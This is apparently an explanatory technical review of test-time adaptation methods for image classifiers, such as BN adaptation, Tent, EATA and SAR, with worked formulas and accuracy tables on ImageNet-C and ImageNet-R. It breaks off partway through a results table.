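# Test-time adaptation on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A

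## How a trained image classifier is adapted to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained machine-learning model to the data on which it runs. They use only the unlabelled test inputs, without the training data, and change either the model or its outputs. Researchers developed many of them on image classifiers and tested them on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital defects, where the gains are large. The gains are smaller, absent or unstable on four test sets that differ from the original ImageNet images in other ways: ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings), ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a classifier got wrong).

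ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class. Its top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the most probable class is the labelled one, so random guessing among 1,000 equally common classes scores 0.1%. The gain of an adaptation method is the model's accuracy after adaptation minus the same model's accuracy without adaptation, in percentage points.

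Accuracy on the validation set predicts accuracy on new images only if they resemble the training images. A change in the kind of image between training and testing is called a distribution shift. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) considers a narrower case, covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between image and label does not. For example, a goldfinch in fog is still a goldfinch, but the classifier may fail to recognise it because fog changes the values computed inside the network.

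Many papers on test-time adaptation use ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the image and rescales the results with batch normalisation (BN). ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, adds an extra vector called the classification token to the sequence, and passes them all through twelve transformer layers. The final classifier uses only the classification token. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation instead of BN, and this difference matters a good deal for adaptation.

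### The setting

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gave the strict version of the problem its usual name, fully test-time adaptation, in which the method has only the trained model and the unlabelled test images. Fine-tuning also needs labels for the new images, and domain adaptation needs the original training data. An earlier approach, test-time training, adds a second task to the original training, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, and continues training on that task during testing. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use any of these three approaches. The model's owner may have withheld the training data for privacy, bandwidth or profit, and even if the data is available, processing a million training images again during testing may take too much computation.

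In the usual experiment, the test images arrive in batches, often of 64. The model classifies each batch once, and those predictions count towards its score. The method then updates the model before the next batch arrives. The reported accuracy is therefore an average over successive versions of the model. With batches of 64, a test set of 50,000 images gives 782 updates. Experimenters normally shuffle the images first, so that each batch holds a mixture of classes, and restore the original parameters before moving on to another test set. Some papers use "episodic" adaptation, which restores the parameters after every batch, or "lifelong" adaptation, which never restores them.

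### BN adaptation

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. BN puts every channel on a common scale. In the notation of Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, an activation x in a given channel becomes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

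where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, so that its output is γx̂ + β. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, over all its images and all positions within them. After training, standard practice freezes both at values estimated from the training set.

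Frozen statistics cause problems when the test images differ from the training images in some uniform way. Suppose a channel has a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring ε, the layer normalizes an activation of 3 to (3 − 2)/1 = +1. If halving the contrast of every test image also halves every activation in the channel, the 3 becomes 1.5, the channel's mean becomes 1 and its standard deviation becomes 0.5. With the training statistics, the layer now returns (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5. ResNet-50 follows many of its BN layers with a function that sets negative values to zero, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 this response would become zero. With statistics from the test images, the layer returns (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = +1, the same value as for the clean image.

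BN adaptation replaces the statistics this way in every BN layer of the network. It needs no gradients and changes no learned weights. Nado and colleagues recompute the statistics for each test batch and call the method prediction-time BN. They trace the idea to AdaBN, an earlier method that computed its statistics from the whole new data set. Some papers use the name AdaBN for all versions.

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the mean and variance. In the last layers of ResNet-50 a channel has only 7 × 7 positions, so a single image supplies 49 values, all from one scene. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the training statistics (subscript s, for source) with those of the n test images (subscript t, for target):

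μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

They call N a pseudo sample size, because the training statistics count as if they came from N images. At N = 0, the formula uses only the test statistics. As N grows without limit, the result approaches the unadapted model. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an N between 8 and 128.

Blending the two sets of statistics reduces noise but leaves the correction incomplete. In the example above, 64 test images and N = 16 give the test statistics a weight of 0.8. The mean becomes 1.2 and the variance 0.4, so the activation of 1.5 becomes about +0.47. With N = 64, the two sets of statistics have equal weight, the mean is 1.5 and the result is 0. Both results improve on the uncorrected value of −0.5 but fall short of the fully corrected value of +1.

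The method can correct only the mean and variance of each channel, whatever the value of N. Schneider and colleagues state that normalisation removes a covariate shift if the shift changes only those two quantities in the features. If a drawing lacks the texture to which a channel responds, rescaling that channel cannot restore the texture.

### Tent: making predictions more confident

BN adaptation ignores what the model predicts. Tent, short for "test entropy", starts from the same recomputed statistics and then uses the predictions as a training signal. For one image with class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

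H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀

with the sum running over all classes c. Entropy is zero when a single class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln 1000 or about 6.91, when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it after looking at CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted set of small images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy were more often right there, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Reducing entropy might then reduce error too.

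The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before the first batch, Tent discards the stored means and variances. It marks the scale γ and shift β of every normalisation layer as adjustable and freezes all other parameters.
2. When a batch arrives, each BN layer in turn computes μ and σ² from that batch. The network returns its predictions, and these count towards the score.
3. Tent averages the entropy over the batch and computes the gradient of that average with respect to every γ and β.
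4. It takes one step downhill, γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the learning rate. The new values first take effect on the next batch.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025, with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Tent adjusts only about 53,000 of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters, because the parameters hold the only information about the training data that the method has, and large changes could destroy it. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update the whole network, it never beat the unadapted model. ViT-B/16 needs only the gradient step, because layer normalisation stores no statistics from training that would have to be discarded or recomputed.

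A case with two classes shows what that step does. Let z be the logit gap, meaning the raw score of class A minus the raw score of class B, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The probability of A is then p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Differentiating with respect to p gives

dH/dp = −ln(p/(1 − p)) = −z

and the derivative of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

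dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

A downhill step moves z in the direction of +z p(1 − p). Since z is positive when A leads and negative when B leads, the image pulls z further towards whichever class already leads. The formula doesn't use the true label, so an image with z = 1, to which the model gives class A a probability of 73%, exerts the same pull of about 0.20 whether it shows an A or a B. The pull is zero at a tie, peaks at about 0.22 near z = 1.5, and falls to 0.03 by z = 5, so fairly unsure predictions have the largest effect.

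The arithmetic is similar with 1,000 classes. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the score of class c is −p꜀(ln p꜀ + H), so a gradient step that lowers H raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds e⁻ᴴ and lowers the others. The leading class is always above this threshold unless all classes are tied, in which case no score changes.

Adaptation can improve accuracy even though each image only reinforces its own current prediction, because all images share one set of scales and shifts and a step cannot suit each image separately. If most of the predictions behind a step are right, the changes that make them more confident may also correct some wrong predictions. If wrong predictions dominate, or if they lean towards the same class, the step spreads the error to other images.

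### Collapse

Minimising entropy can make a model collapse, which means that it assigns every image to the same class, or nearly all images to a handful of classes. Wang and colleagues point out that entropy minimisation on a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all probability to the class that already leads. They rely on batches and shared parameters to prevent this. However, a batch also has a trivial solution, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. On a balanced test set of 1,000 classes, such a model has an accuracy of 0.1%.

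Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded a collapse while running Tent on a version of ResNet-50 without BN, using ImageNet-C images with artificial noise. At severity level 3 of 5, the predictions stayed spread over the classes. At level 5, the model came to predict a single class for every image. The size of the gradient rose sharply as the collapse began, then dropped almost to zero. The two-class formula explains the drop, because p(1 − p) approaches zero as the model becomes fully confident. A collapsed model therefore receives hardly any gradient that could move it back.

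*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends that work by looking for warning signs of collapse in the network's features, which are the numbers that the final classifier receives. It tracks redundancy, which is how strongly different features correlate with each other, and inequity, which is how far the classifier favours particular classes when given the average features of a batch. Under severe noise, inequity grew quickly early in adaptation, while redundancy held steady at first and rose sharply once collapse began. Both stayed within a stable range in the run that did not collapse. The paper's method, SAR², penalises both during adaptation.

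### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

If adapting to some images makes the model worse, one remedy is to leave them out. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice of images matters by adapting ResNet-50 on subsets of a noisy ImageNet-C test set, sorted by entropy. The low-entropy images contributed most of the benefit, and adding images with very high entropy made the result worse. The paper's method, EATA, makes three additions to Tent.

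EATA first checks the entropy H of each prediction and computes no gradient for images where H is above 0.4 ln 1000, about 2.76. A prediction spread evenly over roughly 16 classes has this entropy, so the filter removes only quite undecided predictions. EATA weights the remaining images by exp(2.76 − H), so a near-certain prediction counts about 16 times as much as one just below the threshold. This partly offsets the small gradients of confident predictions. Niu and colleagues chose the factor 0.4 from experiments on a single corruption, Gaussian noise at the highest severity, where values between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best, and then used it for everything else. The same cut-off may not separate good from bad predictions on drawings or unusual photographs.

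The redundancy test removes images that would teach the model little new. EATA keeps a running average of the predictions on the images it has used, and each new batch enters that average with a weight of 0.1. On ImageNet, it skips a new image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and this average is 0.05 or more. When the average is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03, so the image is kept. If one class has a 2% share of the average and the rest is spread evenly, a confident prediction of that class has a similarity of about 0.54, so the image is skipped. Niu and colleagues present the test as a way to save computation, but it also counters one contributor to collapse, because a class that the model predicts too often stops contributing updates. Together, the two filters roughly halve the number of images that need a gradient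 on ImageNet-C.

EATA's third addition is a penalty against forgetting. A model adapted to noisy images may get worse on ordinary ones, so EATA adds to the loss the term

β Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of an adjustable parameter, θᵢ⁰ its original value, ωᵢ its importance, and β a constant (unrelated to the shift of a normalisation layer) that Niu and colleagues set to 2,000 on ImageNet. The importance, called Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the ordinary classification loss with respect to that parameter. Computing it normally requires labels, but EATA uses pseudo-labels, which are the original model's predictions treated as if they were true. EATA computes the importance once, before adaptation starts, on 2,000 unlabelled images of the ordinary kind.

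The penalty departs slightly from the strict setting because it requires 2,000 images that resemble the training data. ETA is the same method without the penalty and doesn't need these images.

### SAR: staying away from sharp minima

SAR, the method in *Towards Stable Test-time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, mainly aims to prevent collapse. Niu and colleagues saw large gradients at the start of a collapse, but found it impractical to discard the images that cause them or to cap the gradients' size, because the typical size varies across models and shifts and no single limit fits. SAR instead filters images by entropy, which has a known range from 0 to ln 1000, using EATA's threshold of 0.4 ln 1000. It drops EATA's weights and redundancy test.

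Some images pass the filter and still produce large gradients. For these SAR changes the way it takes a step. It looks for parameter values around which the entropy stays low in every direction, a flat minimum, so that one bad update does little damage. In place of the entropy E(Θ) at the current parameters Θ, it minimises the highest entropy within a small distance ρ of them:

max E(Θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

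An exact search for the worst ε would be slow, so SAR approximates it with two gradients. It computes the gradient g at Θ and moves uphill by ρ g/‖g‖, with ρ = 0.05. It then computes a second gradient at that worse point and uses it to update the original Θ. The extra work adds little time. On 50,000 images with one graphics processor, Niu and colleagues measured 115 seconds for SAR and 110 for Tent.

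SAR handles the remaining cases of collapse with a reset rule. Collapsed models have extremely low entropy, so SAR keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the original parameters once that average falls below a small threshold. In the 2025 extension, Niu and colleagues report that this happened only three times for SAR in all their experiments. The rule may never trigger for a model that assigns its images to a few wrong classes with moderate confidence.

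### Why SAR's authors avoid batch normalisation

Niu and colleagues also argue that the choice of model matters as much as the choice of method, and they apply SAR to models with group or layer normalisation. Group normalisation computes a mean and variance over groups of channels within a single image. In a vision transformer, layer normalisation computes them over the features of a single patch vector. Neither depends on the other images in the batch, whereas BN statistics from a test batch do. Niu and colleagues name three situations in which this dependence causes problems.

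BN adaptation works less well when a batch contains a mixture of shifts. For example, if half the images in a batch have halved contrast, the channel that had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 now has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.94. An activation of 3 in an unaltered image is then normalized to +1.6, and its counterpart of 1.5 in a low-contrast image is normalized to 0, although both should be +1. BN adaptation therefore suits a systematic shift, one that affects every image in the stream in the same way.

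Small batches are another problem because they give noisy estimates of the mean and variance, which is why Schneider and colleagues blend them with the training statistics. Imbalanced classes are a third problem. If a channel responds to fur and a batch contains only dogs, the dogs raise the batch mean, and subtracting it removes the evidence that would identify them.

The experiments support the argument, with reservations. With ordinary ResNet-50, which uses BN, Tent deteriorated badly once batches fell below about eight images, while the models with group or layer normalisation were much less sensitive to batch size. Those models could still fail under severe corruption. Tent collapsed easily on ResNet-50 with group normalisation, even in the shuffled setting where it worked well with the BN version, though ViT-Base held up better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the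 normalisation layer, because a transformer differs from a convolutional network in many other respects, and the BN and group-normalised versions of ResNet-50 came from different public collections of trained models.

A model without batch normalization (BN) has no stored statistics to replace, so it can't use the most predictable form of adaptation, which also takes the least compute. Most of the remaining methods have the model learn from its own predictions.

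### Four further methods

A low-entropy prediction is not always trustworthy. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduces DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), gives a counterexample from Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate, and the model had relied on the background. DeYO therefore also distorts each image to destroy the object's shape, for instance by shuffling patches, and learns only from images for which this clearly lowers the probability of the pseudo-label.

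*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced SHOT-IM, which freezes the final classifier and trains the rest of the network to make each prediction confident while keeping the predictions as a whole spread over the classes. Requiring this spread directly penalises collapse onto a few classes.

Lee and Chang (2024) introduced continual momentum filtering (CMF) in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-time Adaptation*. CMF treats the parameters produced by each update as noisy and filters them over time to limit the forgetting caused by learning from unreliable predictions.

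FOA, introduced in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), adapts a vision transformer without changing its weights. It adds a few extra input vectors and improves them with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations and favours those that score best, so it needs no gradients. A variation scores well if the model's predictions have low entropy and its feature statistics are close to those of ordinary images, which can be estimated from 32 unlabelled examples. FOA also shifts the final features of the test images towards the average for ordinary images.

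## ImageNet-C: the artificial corruptions on which the methods were developed

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's own validation photographs after a program has damaged them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 photographs at five levels of severity. This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions belong to four groups:

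- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which occurs in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

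Some corruptions vary from image to image (each photograph gets its own fog pattern, for example), but the labels, classes and scenes stay the same. Any accuracy a classifier loses between the validation set and ImageNet-C therefore comes from the corruption, apart from a slight effect of the JPEG compression Hendrycks and Dietterich used to save all the images. They also made one extra corruption per group for development, and asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions.

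In a standard experiment, each test stream contains one corruption at one severity. BN adaptation depends on this arrangement, and its gain almost disappeared when Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions.

### Mean corruption error

Many papers score models on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For a corruption c, let E(c, s) be the model's error rate at severity s, and A(c, s) AlexNet's. The corruption error is

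CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ A(c, s)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and an unadapted ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is relative to AlexNet's error rates, so it is not the percentage of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of those with altered brightness, so ResNet-50's corruption errors of 80 and 57 on these two correspond to error rates of about 71% and 32%. AlexNet's average error over all 15 corruptions is 79%, so a one-point fall in mCE corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.8 points in accuracy.

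### BN adaptation across all severities

Schneider and colleagues tested BN adaptation under two conditions. In full adaptation, they computed the statistics from all 50,000 images of one corruption and severity before classifying any of them. In partial adaptation, the model received batches of eight images and blended each batch's statistics with the training statistics. They chose the blending weight using the four extra corruptions rather than the 15 test corruptions.

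Averaged over all corruptions and severities, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% with full adaptation and to 48.6% with batches of eight images. A single image lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, a gain of about four points in accuracy, when its statistics were blended with training statistics weighted as 16 images. Without blending, the model needed about eight images to beat the unadapted baseline, and the gain levelled off at 16 to 32 images.

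Models other than ResNet-50 also benefited. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 ImageNet models from torchvision, a public library of trained models, and all of them improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. So did models specially trained to resist corruption. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image, rose from 48.3% to 59.8%. The most robust model in the comparison, a larger network called ResNeXt-101 that used two such training schemes, rose from 65.2% to 70.3%.

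These experiments also qualify the case against BN that Niu and colleagues made when they introduced SAR. Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation did a little better than the BN version, with an mCE of 72.4 against 76.7. But BN adaptation lowered the BN version's mCE to 62.2, so having statistics to replace is an advantage when the stream is shuffled and contains a single corruption.

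### Models for which BN adaptation did nothing

BN adaptation did not help models pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. It improved the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. With Instagram pretraining, the same network went only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that very large training sets can remove the shift in means and variances that BN adaptation corrects.

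The training procedure may matter as well as the amount of data. They also tried three networks from SimCLRv2, which first learns from images without labels and then fine-tunes on the ImageNet labels. ResNet-50 improved from 72.4 to 68.0 and ResNet-101 from 66.6 to 65.1, but ResNet-152 got worse, from 63.7 to 64.2. An ordinary ResNet-152 had improved from 69.3 to 58.0.

Other forms of adaptation still helped the pretrained models. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), the smaller Instagram model improved from 51.7 to about 41 by learning from its own predictions, about as much as an ordinary model gains from BN adaptation. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million additional images, improved from 28.3 to 22.0. The stronger models therefore still had room to improve on ImageNet-C, although BN adaptation was of limited use after Instagram pretraining.

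### ResNet-50 at the highest severity

Most later papers use only severity 5, where ResNet-50 has much lower accuracy before adaptation. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods in one framework with batches of 64. The unadapted model averaged 18.2% accuracy over the 15 corruptions. BN adaptation reached 31.7%, Tent 43.8%, SAR 45.9% and EATA 48.3%. Blending in the training statistics raised BN adaptation to 33.7%, a small gain even at this batch size.

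LAME and T3A, which leave the network's features unchanged, did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 18%. LAME adjusts only the output probabilities, so that similar images receive similar predictions, and T3A adjusts only the final classifier. Making several passes over the same images helped somewhat. EATA reached 51.0% after ten passes, but a model that must classify images as they arrive cannot make repeated passes.

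Recent figures are close to these. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) mainly studies adaptation under time limits, but it also tests each method without a limit, again at severity 5 with batches of 64. On ResNet-50, BN adaptation reached 31.7% accuracy, Tent 42.9%, SAR 44.1%, ETA 48.4% and CMF, the best method, 49.1%. CMF dates from 2024 and beats ETA, from 2022, by less than one point, so progress on this model has been slow. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 58 points from the 76.1% it scores on ordinary ImageNet images, and CMF recovers 31 of those points.

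The averages cover very different cases, as these results for ResNet-50 from Sreeram and colleagues show (accuracy in percent):

| Corruption | Unadapted | BN adaptation | Tent | CMF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 3.0 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 37.6 |
| Defocus blur | 17.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 34.9 |
| Fog | 24.0 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Brightness | 59.1 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Contrast | 5.4 | 16.9 | 26.3 | 47.2 |
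| Pixelation | 20.9 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 60.9 |

BN adaptation more than doubled accuracy on pixelated images. Of the 15 corruptions, it lowered accuracy only on defocus blur, by 2.8 points. The unadapted model already did fairly well on the brightness corruption, where no method improved accuracy by as much as nine points.

On Gaussian noise, recomputing the BN statistics alone gives an accuracy of 16.2%, so about five in six of Tent's early predictions are wrong. Tent still reached an average accuracy of 30.0%. Entropy minimisation can evidently improve accuracy even when most predictions are wrong, perhaps because the errors are spread over many classes and partly cancel out.

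The better methods also take longer. On one GPU, Sreeram and colleagues measured 39 milliseconds per batch for the unadapted ResNet-50, 41 for BN adaptation, 97 for Tent, 160 for CMF and 195 for SAR. SAR took twice as long as Tent, whereas Niu and colleagues had measured almost equal times for the two. ETA took 98 milliseconds, about as long as Tent, because the software computed gradients even for the images that ETA filters out.

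### ViT-B/16 at the highest severity

ViT-B/16 withstands corruption much better, averaging 55.5% accuracy without adaptation in the same experiments. BN adaptation does not apply to it. SAR raised its accuracy to 63.8%, ETA to 68.4% and CMF to 69.0%. SPA, a 2025 method, achieved the best result, 70.1%. It alters each image in two ways and trains the model to predict the same class for the altered versions as for the original.

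Tent averaged only 60.0% because its accuracy on fog fell to 2.4%, against 65.7% for the unadapted model. Over the other 14 corruptions, Tent averaged 64.1% and the unadapted model 54.8%. SHOT-IM averaged 52.8% overall, below the unadapted model, and its accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 32.6% to 1.6%, even though its objective penalises collapse. Some methods can therefore fail on ImageNet-C, despite the large average gains.

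*DOME* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure of Tent on fog, at 2.3% accuracy. DeYO averaged 66.4% in *DOME* but 61.4% in the experiments of Sreeram and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from fog, where DeYO scored 69.5% in *DOME* and 1.8% in the other study, so a collapse on one of 15 streams can change how a method ranks.

DOME reached 66.7%. It uses a separate encoder to describe each image's style and passes that description to the classifier while the classifier minimises entropy. Xu and colleagues had trained the encoder on the same 15 corruption types, applied to other photographs. This gave DOME an advantage over methods first exposed to the corruptions during the test.

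The table collects the averages at severity 5 (accuracy in percent; a dash means no result):

| Method | ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50, Sreeram and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Sreeram and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 18.2 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| BN adaptation | 31.7 | 31.7 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.8 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| SAR | 45.9 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
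| EATA | 48.3 | – | – | – |
| ETA | – | 48.4 | 68.4 | – |
| SHOT-IM | – | 42.4 | 52.8 | – |
| DeYO | – | 48.8 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| CMF | – | 49.1 | 69.0 | – |
| FOA | – | – | – | 66.3 |
| SPA | – | – | 70.1 | – |
| DOME | – | – | – | 66.7 |

### The yardstick for the other test sets

For comparison, ResNet-50 at severity 5 gains about 14 points from BN adaptation and 24 to 31 points from methods that also learn from predictions. ViT-B/16 gains roughly 8 to 15 points from a method that does not collapse, and 4 or 5 from Tent.

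A smaller gain on another test set does not by itself mean that a method has failed. The results on brightness suggest that a model with high starting accuracy has less to recover. The number of test images also matters, because methods that update the model improve as they go, and a smaller test set gives them less time to do so. In the experiments of Sreeram and colleagues, ETA on ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 33.4% over the first 18 batches of each corruption, not far above BN adaptation, and 48.4% over all 50,000 images.

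## ImageNet-R: gains on paintings, cartoons and other renditions

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, shown as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced it to test whether classifiers still recognise an object without its natural texture. The people who collected the original ImageNet were instructed to include only photographs, so models trained on it have seen few renditions.

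To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for a class name combined with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid online workers picked out the images that showed the class. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that fitted more than one class. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its 200 classes, so results on the two test sets are not fully independent.

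ImageNet-R uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries. With all 1,000 classes, the workers would also have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, which is hard even in photographs. Using fewer and more distinct classes makes the labels more reliable and means that wrong answers are clear mistakes.

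ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions. This 56-point drop is almost as large as the model's 58-point drop on ImageNet-C at severity 5, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the smaller gains on ImageNet-R.

### Scoring a 1,000-class model on 200 classes

A standard ImageNet model outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes, 800 of which don't occur in ImageNet-R. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions to the 200 classes that do. If a model gives a cartoon goldfish a probability of 0.5 for an absent class, 0.2 for goldfish and less for every other class, the restriction changes its prediction to goldfish, which is correct. It also raises the accuracy of random guessing from 0.1% to 0.5%. The studies below all start from an accuracy of 36.2% for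 the unadapted ResNet-50, so they presumably score it the same way.

The scoring rule applies only to the final prediction. An adaptation method can compute its loss on all 1,000 outputs or only on the 200 for ImageNet-R's classes, and for some methods this choice affects the results.

The clearest case is SHOT-IM, whose loss is the average entropy of the individual predictions minus the entropy of the average prediction. On a set with 200 equally common classes, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a loss of 0 − ln 200, or −5.30. A classifier that spreads its confident answers evenly over all 1,000 classes has a lower loss of −ln 1000, or −6.91, even though it assigns 80% of the images to absent classes. Scoring ignores those classes, which hides part of the damage, but the updates that push images towards them also alter the features used to recognise the other 200. If the loss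 uses only the 200 outputs, this conflict disappears.

ETA has a milder version of the problem. Its redundancy test skips an image if the similarity between its prediction and the running average of predictions exceeds 0.05. With 1,000 equally common classes, a fully confident prediction stays below this limit. If the average is spread evenly over only 200 classes, the similarity is 1/√200, about 0.07, and ETA skips the image. With a perfect classifier, ETA would then train only on images from classes that were rare in the recent average. In practice, the average covers a limited number of recent images and is uneven, so many images still pass.

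Tent and SAR have no term that depends on class balance, but BN adaptation depends on it indirectly. Photographs of 200 classes may produce different channel means from photographs of all 1,000, and BN adaptation removes that difference along with any caused by style.

### BN adaptation

Schneider and colleagues recomputed the BN statistics on batches of 2,048 renditions, without blending in the training statistics. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and seven models with special training. Stylised training gives photographs the textures of paintings, and adversarial noise training adds noise chosen to mislead the model. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, passes each training photograph through an image-processing network whose weights and signals have been randomly disturbed. All models are ResNet-50 except the last (accuracy in percent, gains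 in points):

| Training | Unadapted | BN adaptation | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 36.2 | 40.1 | 3.9 |
| Stylised | 41.4 | 45.8 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial noise | 39.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 |
| Stylised and adversarial noise | 46.2 | 48.0 | 1.8 |
| AugMix | 41.0 | 44.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2 | 47.5 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | 51.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 3.9 |

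BN adaptation improved every model. The specially trained models gained between 1.8 and 5.3 points, and the gains did not clearly shrink as starting accuracy rose. The ResNeXt-101 gained exactly as much as the ordinary ResNet-50, although its starting accuracy was 16 points higher. BN adaptation and robust training therefore correct partly different errors on renditions, and a user can combine them.

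A ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 38.8% without adaptation. That is better than the unadapted BN version but 1.3 points below the adapted one.

BN adaptation needs larger batches on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Without blending, ResNet-50 needed about eight images to beat its unadapted accuracy on ImageNet-C, but more than 32 on ImageNet-R. This is probably because noise in the estimated statistics does similar harm on both test sets, while adaptation helps less on renditions. The mixture of styles may add to the noise, since a batch can contain an embroidered hen, a graffiti shark and a plastic pizza. Schneider and colleagues still class the shift in ImageNet-R as systematic, because statistics computed over many renditions do help. Increasing the batch size beyond 64 helps little. Sreeram and colleagues measured 39.6% with batches of 64, half a point below the result with 2,048.

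### Eleven methods in a single pass

Sreeram and colleagues tested eleven methods on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, nine of them with ResNet-50 and ten with ViT-B/16. In the untimed condition, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished its update, so slow methods face no penalty. ImageNet-R provides 468 batches of 64 images, compared with 781 for each corruption in ImageNet-C, so methods that improve gradually have fewer batches in which to do so.

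Each method ran once, with the default settings that its developers supply. The results therefore show what a user can expect without tuning, and differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in points in brackets:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 36.2 | 59.5 |
| LAME | 36.1 (−0.1) | 59.3 (−0.2) |
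| NEO | 39.0 (+2.8) | 60.5 (+1.0) |
| BN adaptation | 39.6 (+3.4) | – |
| SHOT-IM | 41.4 (+5.2) | 52.7 (−6.8) |
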